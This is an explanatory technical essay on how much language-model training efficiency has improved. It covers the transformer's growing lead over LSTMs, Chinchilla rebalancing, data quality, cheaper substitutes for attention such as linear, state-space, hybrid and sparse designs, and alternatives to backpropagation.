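To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text. They tuned the step size for each design and fitted a curve to the lowest losses at each level of compute, C, after subtracting a floor of 1.9:

LSTM: 39.7·C^-0.067

Transformer with parts from around 2017: 74.9·C^-0.089

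Modern transformer: 86.2·C^-0.093

The exponent changed a lot with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, but hardly at all with the improvements made after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets, the curves give a factor of about 77, not far from the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the transformer.

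For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, at which the second curve gives a reducible loss of 0.81. The LSTM's reducible loss, 39.7·C^-0.067, falls to 0.81 at about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,400 times as much computation. With unrounded exponents, the factor is 1,309.

Part of this factor comes from a later correction, Chinchilla rebalancing. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into model size, using 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the training tokens for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Later work traced the difference to the small size of the models in the Kaplan study, the parameters left out of its count, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

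For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2020 advice is to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the wasted compute by applying Hoffmann's scaling law to both the old recipe and the new one. The two do equally well near 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the old one uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 times as much at 10²³. The gain from the new recipe therefore also depends on scale, even though the exponents in the scaling law stay the same.

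The factor of 3.7 is a rough estimate. It assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they did. It also uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, and the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a little over 2.

Dividing 1,309 by 3.7 leaves a factor of about 352 for the change from LSTMs to transformers trained by the 2020 recipe. All the other improvements, mainly mixture-of-experts designs, contribute a factor of 2.6. Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, which lets Gundlach and colleagues divide the total into shares.

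| Change | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else tested or estimated | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to a gain of 2.1 times a year. It is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the difference might come from better data, better tokens or many small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. The first version of their paper, from 2025, gave a total of 6,930. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700 to that total, or 89% on a logarithmic scale.

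### How far the curves are extended

The largest LSTM in these experiments had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 comparison depends on extrapolating the LSTM's curve to nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more. Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much compute.

Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead held the curve's constant factor fixed, which also changed the predicted losses at small scales, the total gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the estimated shares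 are more reliable than the estimated total.

The set-up may also have favoured the LSTM, because each text was only 128 tokens long, which would hide its poor use of distant context. Or it may have favoured the transformer, because training passed the LSTM's error signal back over only 32 tokens, and researchers have spent years tuning transformers at large scale while hardly anyone has done so for LSTMs. Transformers also had the steeper curve in Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, which gives the result some independent support.

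A larger experiment could test the claim directly. The fitted curves predict that an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would only match a modern transformer trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Both runs would be small compared with the largest training runs, which have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Forethought used figures from the first version of the paper to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of higher spending. The gain is 21,400-fold if budgets grow as they did, but 155-fold if compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the halving time lengthens from about 7 months to 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from replacing the LSTM, so progress since then looks much slower.

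### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in a transformer layer with several networks called experts. A small routing network selects a few of them for each token. A layer that has eight experts and uses two per token stores four times as many feed-forward weights as it uses for any one token, so the model can hold more knowledge without more FLOP per token. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter then applies only to the parameters in use.

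Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design, because the routing is hard to get right in small models. From other papers, they estimated that it reduces compute by at most a factor of 2, and they treated this saving as the same at every scale. Forethought cites two papers that found larger savings, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both papers, the saving grew with compute.

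If the factor at 2023 budgets were 7 instead of 2, the total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and improvements that do not depend on scale would make up only about 3% of it. This would support the claim that the important gains depend on scale. But it would also mean that the transformer was one of two new designs since 2017 to bring such a gain, and that researchers had badly underestimated the other.

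### Better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include every gain that extra compute does not explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of this remainder comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter them heavily and add synthetic text generated by other models, often for particular tasks. Ho considers synthetic data the strongest part of the argument, because a small model can learn from a larger one's output with far less compute of its own, as DistilBERT did.

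*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, compared the savings from better training text with those from better recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because loss depends on the text a model trains on. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

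Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. If they were fully independent, changing both should cut computation by a factor of 44, but the combined gain they report, 1.57 times a year, comes to a factor of only about 15 over six years. The newest recipe evidently adds little when the newest data is already in use. The parts that Gundlach and colleagues tested also saved less together than separately.

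The result also depends on the test questions. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the 2019 text, probably because such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The advantage of filtering may shrink in larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

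Data quality is therefore a good explanation for part of the gain on benchmarks, especially for small models. It explains less of the factor of 22,000, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed test texts. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web collections differ in efficiency by at most a factor of 3. Millidge himself sees signs that real changes to algorithms, such as workable reinforcement learning and new optimizers, have contributed more recently.

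### Estimates of 3 to 20 times a year

Several newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and others, puts models on a common scale and compares their capability with their training compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls after that model appears. Parker Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also fitted a statistical model. Ho's survey lists the results.

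| Estimate | Compute saved per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| The same, comparing individual models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| The same, by simple regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

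Comparisons between individual models are especially noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Ho estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

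Ho's own best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including gains from better data and post-training. He says this estimate could easily change. He is also uneasy that it implies DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, when the two models do not look that different. Among policy publications, the International AI Safety Report gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60.

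Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together improve efficiency by a factor of about 4 a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that this is far too high for learning algorithms. Excluding the transformer itself and the correction of its settings, he counts a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps 2 for tricks their study left out. Together these multiply to less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, whereas a factor of 4 a year would multiply to about 16,000 over seven years.

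Byrnes suspects that some of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers bring the share back up to 60%, they might record a gain of 1.5 times. But anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice.

This explanation is plausible, though Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about the subject. Amodei can also see methods that Anthropic has not published, and the public experiments cannot rule out that such methods save a great deal of computation.

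### GPT-2 as a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids several of these problems by keeping the data and model size constant. In this public competition, which has run since 2024, entrants train a model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest run wins. Every record comes with its code and training curve.

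The winning methods use roughly 30 times fewer FLOP than a model built like the smallest GPT-2. This is a gain of about 1.6 times a year over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. Better use of the chips added only about 10% over the whole competition, although the starting program was already well optimised. The yearly rate may overstate progress, because competitors tune their methods to this one target, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, doubts that some of the tricks would help larger models.

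Karpathy's nanochat has the broader target of matching the full-size GPT-2's score on a range of tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 chips, and nanochat takes three hours on eight newer ones. The cost fell 600-fold, halving every 9 months. Byrnes attributes much of the fall to cheaper hardware and better data, leaving a factor of 5 for learning algorithms, an improvement of only 26% a year. The overall rate is therefore misleadingly close to the one Ho and colleagues found for compute.

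### Many new algorithms or one large step

For small-scale pretraining, the experimental results agree with each other more closely than the headline figures do. The speedrun gives an efficiency gain of 60% a year with fixed data, and Patel and Han's comparison of recipes gives 24%. Better algorithms have kept appearing, but at these rates a tenfold saving takes between 5 and 11 years. An estimate reaches 3 times a year or more only if it also counts better data, the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, or both.

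The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as training compute increases, even if the transformer's design stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, the lead would grow by about 63% a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found algorithms suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing, and that with fixed budgets they might have found better ways to use small ones. Most of the estimates leave out gains made after pretraining. Ho and a colleague estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gained as much on some tests as they would have from roughly 10 times the training compute, though such models use much more compute per answer.

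The evidence suggests that pretraining became more efficient between 2012 and 2023 mainly through one large step, the transformer, whose benefit grew with the amount of compute used, rather than through a steady stream of equally important inventions. The size of that step is much less certain, because it depends on how LSTMs would have performed with more compute than anyone has used to train them.

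## Cheaper substitutes for the transformer's attention

If one new design brought most of the efficiency gain since 2012, another might do the same. Most candidates replace attention, because it is the part of a transformer whose computation per token grows with the length of the text. How much computation they could save depends on attention's share of the total, which is very small for short texts.

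### How much there is to save

Suppose each token's vector has d numbers. A transformer layer of the usual proportions has about 12d² weights, and applying them takes 24d² FLOP per token. Comparing the token's query with n keys takes 2dn FLOP, and averaging n values takes another 2dn. These two steps therefore take 4dn/(24d²) = n/(6d) times as many FLOP as applying the weights, so the amounts are equal when n = 6d.

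OpenAI's GPT-3 has vectors of 12,288 numbers, so attention would take most of the computation only on inputs longer than 73,728 tokens, and GPT-3 could process at most 2,048. The table shows how much computation a model of this width would save if attention required none.

| Length of text | Attention relative to weights, last token | Largest saving, last token | Largest saving, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
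| 2,048 | 0.03 | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |
| 16,384 | 0.22 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 73,728 | 1.0 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 13.6 | 15 times | 8 times |

The saving over the whole text is smaller because the average token has only half the text before it. Kaplan and colleagues get n/12d for the same reason. If attention had required no compute, GPT-3's training compute would have been little more than 1% lower.

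Texts have since become much longer because people now use language models for tasks with hundreds of steps, and the model rereads the record of those steps. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model of that name on stretches of 64,000 tokens, and it can read a million. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which applies only some of its weights to each token, so attention starts to take more computation than the weights at a shorter text length.

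Long texts also fill memory with stored keys and values, which the chip has to read again for each new token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes of them per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens therefore take up about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with about 390 gigabytes in the first model.

### Attention as a running sum

In ordinary attention, the weight that token t gives to an earlier token i is proportional to exp(qₜ·kᵢ). Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where φ turns a query or key into a list of D numbers. Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra, in *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits*, credit the idea to Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020). Leaving out the division that makes the weights add up to 1, the output is

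oₜ = Σᵢ (φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ.

Every term contains the same φ(qₜ), so a program can add up the rest once and reuse the sum:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ and oₜ = Sₜφ(qₜ).

S is a d-by-D matrix. Updating and reading it takes about 4dD FLOP per token regardless of the text's length, and the program no longer needs the old keys and values. But no finite list of numbers reproduces the exponential exactly, and the sum mixes all the tokens together.

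In a small example of this mixing, each value is a single number, each key is a pair of numbers, and φ is left out. Storing 4 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) makes the state (4, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 4. Storing 6 under the key (0.6, 0.8) then changes the state to (7.6, 7.8), and the same query returns 7.6 instead of 4.

The delta rule reduces this damage. It first looks up what the state already returns for the new key, and adds only the difference. Here the state returns 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, so the rule adds 1.2 instead of 6, and the state becomes (4.72, 3.96). The new key now returns exactly 6, and the old ones return 4.72 and 3.96 instead of 4 and 3. Gated DeltaNet, a design that several recent models use, combines this rule with a forgetting factor α:

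Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

The network computes α and β from the current token. An α near zero clears the state, much as the forget gate does in an LSTM. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a separate α for each entry of the key, so it can keep some of the stored content while discarding the rest.

### State-space models

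State-space models reach a similar formula from control engineering, which describes a system by a hidden state h that changes with its input x:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and yₜ = Chₜ.

In early versions such as S4, the matrices A, B and C are the same for every token. The output is then a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, which a chip can compute for all positions at once. However, an important word fades from the state as fast as an unimportant one. Mamba, published in 2023, computes the step size, B and C from the current token, so the content of a token affects how strongly it enters the state and how long older content stays there.

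Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe how its successors changed the state. Mamba-2 multiplies each head's state by a single number aₜ at every step:

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + bₜuₜᵀ and yₜ = Hₜᵀcₜ.

This is linear attention with a forgetting factor, where b is the key, u the value and c the query. One version of Mamba-3 reads and writes the state in several directions at once. That adds arithmetic but may take little extra time, since the chip often waits for memory anyway.

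These models are recurrent, but they avoid the LSTM's slow step-by-step training, because the new state is simply a multiple of the old one plus something that does not depend on it. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form:

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + u₁) + u₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂u₁ + u₂).

A program can therefore process separate stretches of a text in parallel and join the results.

### Why a fixed state loses exact recall

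A state of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. A million 16-bit numbers hold 16 million bits, and an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so such a state can't store much more than 960,000 arbitrary tokens word for word, however it is trained. Full attention has no such limit because its memory grows with the text.

Trained models lose accuracy long before they reach this limit. In 2024, Arora and colleagues compared the errors of several designs of language model and found that one skill, associative recall, accounted for most of the gap. A model performs associative recall when it repeats something from earlier in the text, such as the name of a function in a program. In their test version, the model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and must then give the partners of A, C, F and E.

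This skill explained over 80% of the difference in language-modelling quality between transformers and models built from gated convolutions, an early kind of substitute. The researchers also trained newer designs with 1.3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and tested how well they found information in documents. One of these designs was Based, their own version of linear attention.

| Design | Shortfall against the transformer, 1,000-token documents | 2,000-token documents |
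|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 42% | 55% |
| Based | 27% | 41% |

Both fell further behind as the documents got longer, which is consistent with the state filling up. But these models are from 2024, and later ones such as Gated DeltaNet update the state more selectively.

### Hybrids

A hybrid keeps full attention in some layers for exact recall and uses a method that needs less computation in the others. Tan and colleagues give Jamba as an early example, with about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. The other layers may also use sliding-window attention, which compares each token with only the last few thousand tokens. The work in the full-attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length. If one layer in eight has full attention, comparing tokens takes at least an eighth of the work it would take with full attention in every layer, however long the text.

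The choice of which layers keep full attention affects how well the model handles long texts. The Chinese company Zhipu AI took a trained transformer with 9 billion parameters and limited attention in every second layer to a window of 4,096 tokens. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model's score on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, fell by 30 points at 128,000 tokens. The loss was much smaller when the company searched for the layers that most needed full attention and kept it in those.

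### Sparse attention with an indexer

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all tokens but reads only a few of them for each query. The hard part is choosing them without doing the full comparison first. DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, uses a small extra network called an indexer. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), the indexer gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t,

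Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ max(0, qₜⱼ·kₛ),

with its own queries and keys, which are much shorter than the ordinary ones. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the k tokens with the highest scores. That part of the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the indexer still scores every pair of tokens.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method from the Chinese company MiniMax that selects blocks of 128 tokens. The choice of blocks, like the perceptron's threshold, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the language-modelling loss cannot train the indexer. A separate loss therefore trains the indexer to imitate the weights of the main attention.

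Their formula for the number of FLOP also shows how far the savings can go. Each query reads at most 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. If full attention takes R times as much work as the indexer, the new method reduces the work of attention by a factor of

R/(1 + 4,096R/n).

For texts of about a million tokens, Lai and colleagues report a factor of 28.4, which implies that R is about 32. The factor would rise to 31.6 at ten million tokens but would never exceed 32, because the indexer makes the quadratic part of the work much smaller without removing it.

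DeepSeek's V4 models go further by merging neighbouring tokens into single entries before the indexer scores them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that, with a million tokens in memory, the larger model needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10% of its memory for keys and values. Part of the FLOP saving comes from using less precise numbers, because the estimate counts each low-precision operation as a fraction of a full one.

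In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, some layers reuse the tokens that an earlier layer selected. In the second half of the network, the first indexer scans the whole text, which still takes more work as the text gets longer, but it passes on a shortlist of, for example, 16,384 entries, and later indexers search only that list. As a result, lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens increases the work of generating a token by only a quarter. With full attention in a model of GPT-3's width, the work would increase about 14-fold.

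### Lower bounds

Keles and colleagues, and also Alman and Song, proved that if a well-known conjecture is true, even an algorithm that avoids comparing all pairs can't compute full attention in essentially fewer than n² steps in the worst case. Their argument starts from the problem of deciding, given two lists of n vectors made of 0s and 1s, whether some vector in one list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the other.

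A single attention head can solve this puzzle. In the simplest form of the construction used in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026), each −a is a query and each b is a key with a value of 1. One more token has an all-zero key and a value of 2. The scores −a·b are never above zero and reach zero only for a matching pair. If the head puts all its weight on the highest scores, a query without a match returns 2, and a query with at least one match returns at most 1.5. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes the softmax put almost all its weight on the highest ones.

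A fast way to compute attention would therefore also quickly solve the puzzle and satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false settings of N variables that meet a list of conditions. Satisfiability can be turned into the puzzle by splitting the variables into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) possible settings. Each half-setting becomes a vector with one entry per condition, which is 1 if the half-setting fails to meet that condition and 0 otherwise. Two half-settings, one from each half, together meet every condition exactly when the dot product of their vectors is zero. Checking all pairs takes about 2^N steps, as many as trying every setting of the variables.

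The strong exponential time hypothesis is that no algorithm for satisfiability is substantially faster than this. For example, none could take only 2^(0.99N) steps. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and it is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, but decades of work on satisfiability have not refuted it. Saha and colleagues extended the result from one attention head to whole transformers by showing that computing many heads and layers together takes essentially as long as computing them separately.

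These theorems apply only to computing attention, but Alman and Yu's result also limits successors to the transformer that don't compute it. They considered the task of finding the two most similar documents in a large collection. A transformer can do this task. Under the same kind of conjecture, no algorithm can do it in substantially less than quadratic time, so any model that runs that fast must fail on some inputs.

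These bounds apply to the worst case, and ordinary text may be much easier. Alman and Song also found a nearly linear method for approximating attention when the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough. The bounds still allow constant-factor savings, such as MiniMax's factor of 32. Many useful tasks also do not require comparing every pair of tokens. Finding one fact in a long document, for example, takes only a single pass.

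### What open-weight models use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so the evidence comes mostly from developers that release their models' weights. Details of the models below come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) for Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) for GLM-5.2.

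| Model | Type | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | Hybrid | Linear attention with some full attention |
| MiniMax-M2 | Full | Full attention throughout |
| MiniMax-M3 | Sparse | Each query reads up to 16 blocks of 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Sparse | 21 layers read 512 selected entries, 20 read the text compressed 128 to 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Sparse | Every four sparse layers share an indexer |
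| Qwen3.5 | Hybrid | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full one |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid | Kimi Delta Attention in most layers |
| Nemotron-H | Hybrid | Mamba-2 layers with some full attention |

Lai and colleagues also list OpenAI's open-weight models and Xiaomi's MiMo as hybrids with sliding windows. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) finds that leading model families now use subquadratic attention in most of their layers. It counts sparse attention as subquadratic, although the selection step still reads all the stored keys. Tan and colleagues reviewed 59 model releases and found growing variety in their designs, but the strongest open models still keep some way of looking up individual tokens.

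MiniMax's first large models in 2025 were hybrids with linear attention, but M2, released later that year, went back to full attention. Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team found a test that tracked this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether other weaknesses remained.

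The software was another obstacle. According to Sun, linear attention should in theory need less computation than full attention from a few thousand tokens. In practice, chips running it often sat idle while waiting for data from memory. It was also more sensitive to rounding and did not yet work well with the usual method of reusing stored results when requests start with the same text. The software may have improved since. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites several studies in which linear attention processes text faster than full attention from about 8,000 tokens.

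MiniMax had also tried sliding windows for M2. On one RULER task at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version 72, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Sun suspects that the score fell because MiniMax converted a finished model. Attention heads that look up distant tokens form early in pretraining, and later training hardly changes them. Zhipu's test also converted a finished model, so the same could explain part of its 30-point loss.

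In 2026, MiniMax moved to sparse attention with M3. To test the method, Lai and colleagues trained a model with 109 billion parameters from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. It did about as well on benchmarks as a model with full attention, and at a context length of a million tokens it processed its input 14.2 times faster and generated text 7.6 times faster. This is good evidence that sparse attention loses little when a model trains with it from the start. But MiniMax ran the comparison itself, and its earlier hybrid had also looked fine on benchmarks.

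### Subquadratic and Pathway

Two companies claim to have gone further. Subquadratic, a small firm in Miami, announced a sparse method in 2026 and says its selection step is also linear. Its *SubQ 1.1 Small Technical Report* claims 64.5 times less compute than full attention at a million tokens. The news site Verdict reports that the company has since conceded that it did not train its model from scratch, and that its claim of linear selection remains unverified.

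An indexer that compares all pairs could also reach the factor of 64.5 if it were small enough, so that figure does not show whether the method is linear. Measuring how the factor changes with length would be a better test. If the method is linear, the saving should be about 12 times larger at 12 million tokens, or nearly 800-fold, whereas with a quadratic indexer it would level off.

Some independent evidence suggests that the model itself works. The data firm Appen found near-perfect retrieval at 6 and 12 million tokens, which would be compatible with the lower bounds because finding single items does not require comparing every pair of tokens. On a harder test that requires combining several pieces of information, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* reports 83 for a research version and 65.9 for the production model. A third party has verified only the 65.9, which is below the 74 that the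 company lists for GPT-5.5.

Pathway's BDH-CQ, published in August 2026, departs further from the transformer. It stores a task's examples in a recurrent memory, then improves its answer by repeatedly updating internal numbers, without writing out its reasoning. It has only 150 million parameters. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that it solved 29.5% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each and at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* quotes Łukasz Kaiser, who helped invent the transformer, as saying he replicated the result.

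The score is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence that BDH-CQ's design could replace the transformer. Pathway trained the model on puzzles of this kind and compared its cost with GPT-5.6 Luna's, a general language model that scored slightly higher for about 11 times the price. A specialised model should be cheaper at its own task, whatever its design. Live Science notes that many models score far higher. Pathway plans a version with 600 billion parameters and a language model, which would test the design much better.

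### Longer texts or a steeper scaling law

Sun calls the race for efficient attention "a race to save compute", and adds that anyone who wanted the same quality from fewer training tokens would probably work on something other than attention. The measurements fit this view, since MiniMax's sparse model matched but did not beat full attention after training on the same amount of text. In the scaling law, such a method lowers the FLOP spent on each token but leaves the loss for a given number of parameters and tokens about the same.

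For training on texts of a fixed length, more efficient attention saves a smaller share of the compute as models grow, because the weights account for more of the computation in a wider model. With 8,192 tokens, eliminating attention's compute entirely would reduce the total by a factor of 1.9 at the width of the smallest GPT-2, but by a factor of only 1.06 at the width of GPT-3. By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with training compute.

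The saving grows with the length of the text, up to the ceiling set by the indexer or by the remaining full-attention layers. This matters a great deal for models that read whole code collections or work on a task for hours, and it may make new kinds of training practical. But it isn't evidence of a better exponent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a third of the parameters of the larger V4 model and performs about as well before post-training, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes this partly to better training data.

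Showing that a substitute has a steeper scaling law would require training both designs at many sizes, in experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues. *Fast and Simplex* fit scaling curves and reported a better exponent on reasoning and knowledge tests, but its form of attention compares tokens in threes and so needs more computation per token.

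## Attempts to replace backpropagation and improve gradient descent

The substitutes for attention change what a network computes, but developers still train these networks with backpropagation and gradient descent. Some researchers want to replace backpropagation, while others keep it and try to make more progress with each gradient. Replacing backpropagation could reduce the arithmetic in each training step by at most a factor of about 3, so a larger gain would have to come from fewer steps, less data or a different kind of hardware.

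### Reasons to look for something else

Backpropagation needs a lot of memory to store values from the forward pass. It also prevents layers from updating independently, because the first layer can't update its weights until the signal has gone through every later layer and come back. Finally, it needs a useful slope at every operation, which rules out parts that output only whole numbers.

Backpropagation also seems hard for neurons to carry out. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, describe two serious objections. The first, called the weight transport problem, is that backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that the forward pass used, so a brain would need a second set of connections with exactly the same strengths. The second is that the errors must travel without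 changing the activity of the neurons they pass through, which doesn't fit what biologists know about feedback in the brain. Many alternatives to backpropagation began as attempts to avoid these problems.

### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random weights. This can work because the forward weights tend to adapt to the random ones, as the two-weight network y = v·tanh(wx) shows. Suppose x = 2, the target is 1, w = 0.25 and v = −0.5, and a fixed weight of 0.5 replaces v in the backward pass. The output is too low, so the rule raises w. At first this lowers the output further, because v is negative. But it also increases the hidden unit's value, which makes v rise faster, because the update to v is proportional to that value. With a step size of 0.1, v becomes positive after seven updates. From then on it has the same sign as the fixed weight, and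 w moves in the right direction.

Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation. Target propagation trains extra connections to invert each layer and uses them to turn the desired output into a target for every layer below. Both methods came fairly close to backpropagation on small images but did very badly on ImageNet. The first three rows below are for networks in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image but shares no weights with other units, as in the brain.

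| Training method | Top-5 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Target propagation, best version | 94.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 82.5% |
| Backpropagation | 49.1% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 40.2% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5%. Feedback alignment gave a worse result than backpropagation without reducing the arithmetic per step. Bartunov and colleagues thought that better tuning might help and that it was too early to rule these methods out.

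### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

In a predictive coding network, the values in a layer can differ from what the layer's weights would compute from the layer below. The network's energy measures these differences:

E = ½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

where hₖ holds the values of layer k and fₖ is the layer's usual calculation. An ordinary forward pass makes every difference zero. Equilibrium propagation then adds the loss, multiplied by a small number β, and lets all the values settle at the new minimum. The output moves slightly towards the target, which creates a difference at the last layer. The layer below shifts to reduce it, and so on down the network. Each weight then changes so as to reduce the difference at its own layer.

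For the two-weight network with v = 0.5 and β = 0.01, the values settle with a difference of 0.0076 at the output and 0.0038 at the hidden unit. Dividing by β gives 0.76 and 0.38. Backpropagation gives −0.769 and −0.384 for the same network, so the two methods agree to about 1% apart from the sign, and the gap disappears as β approaches zero.

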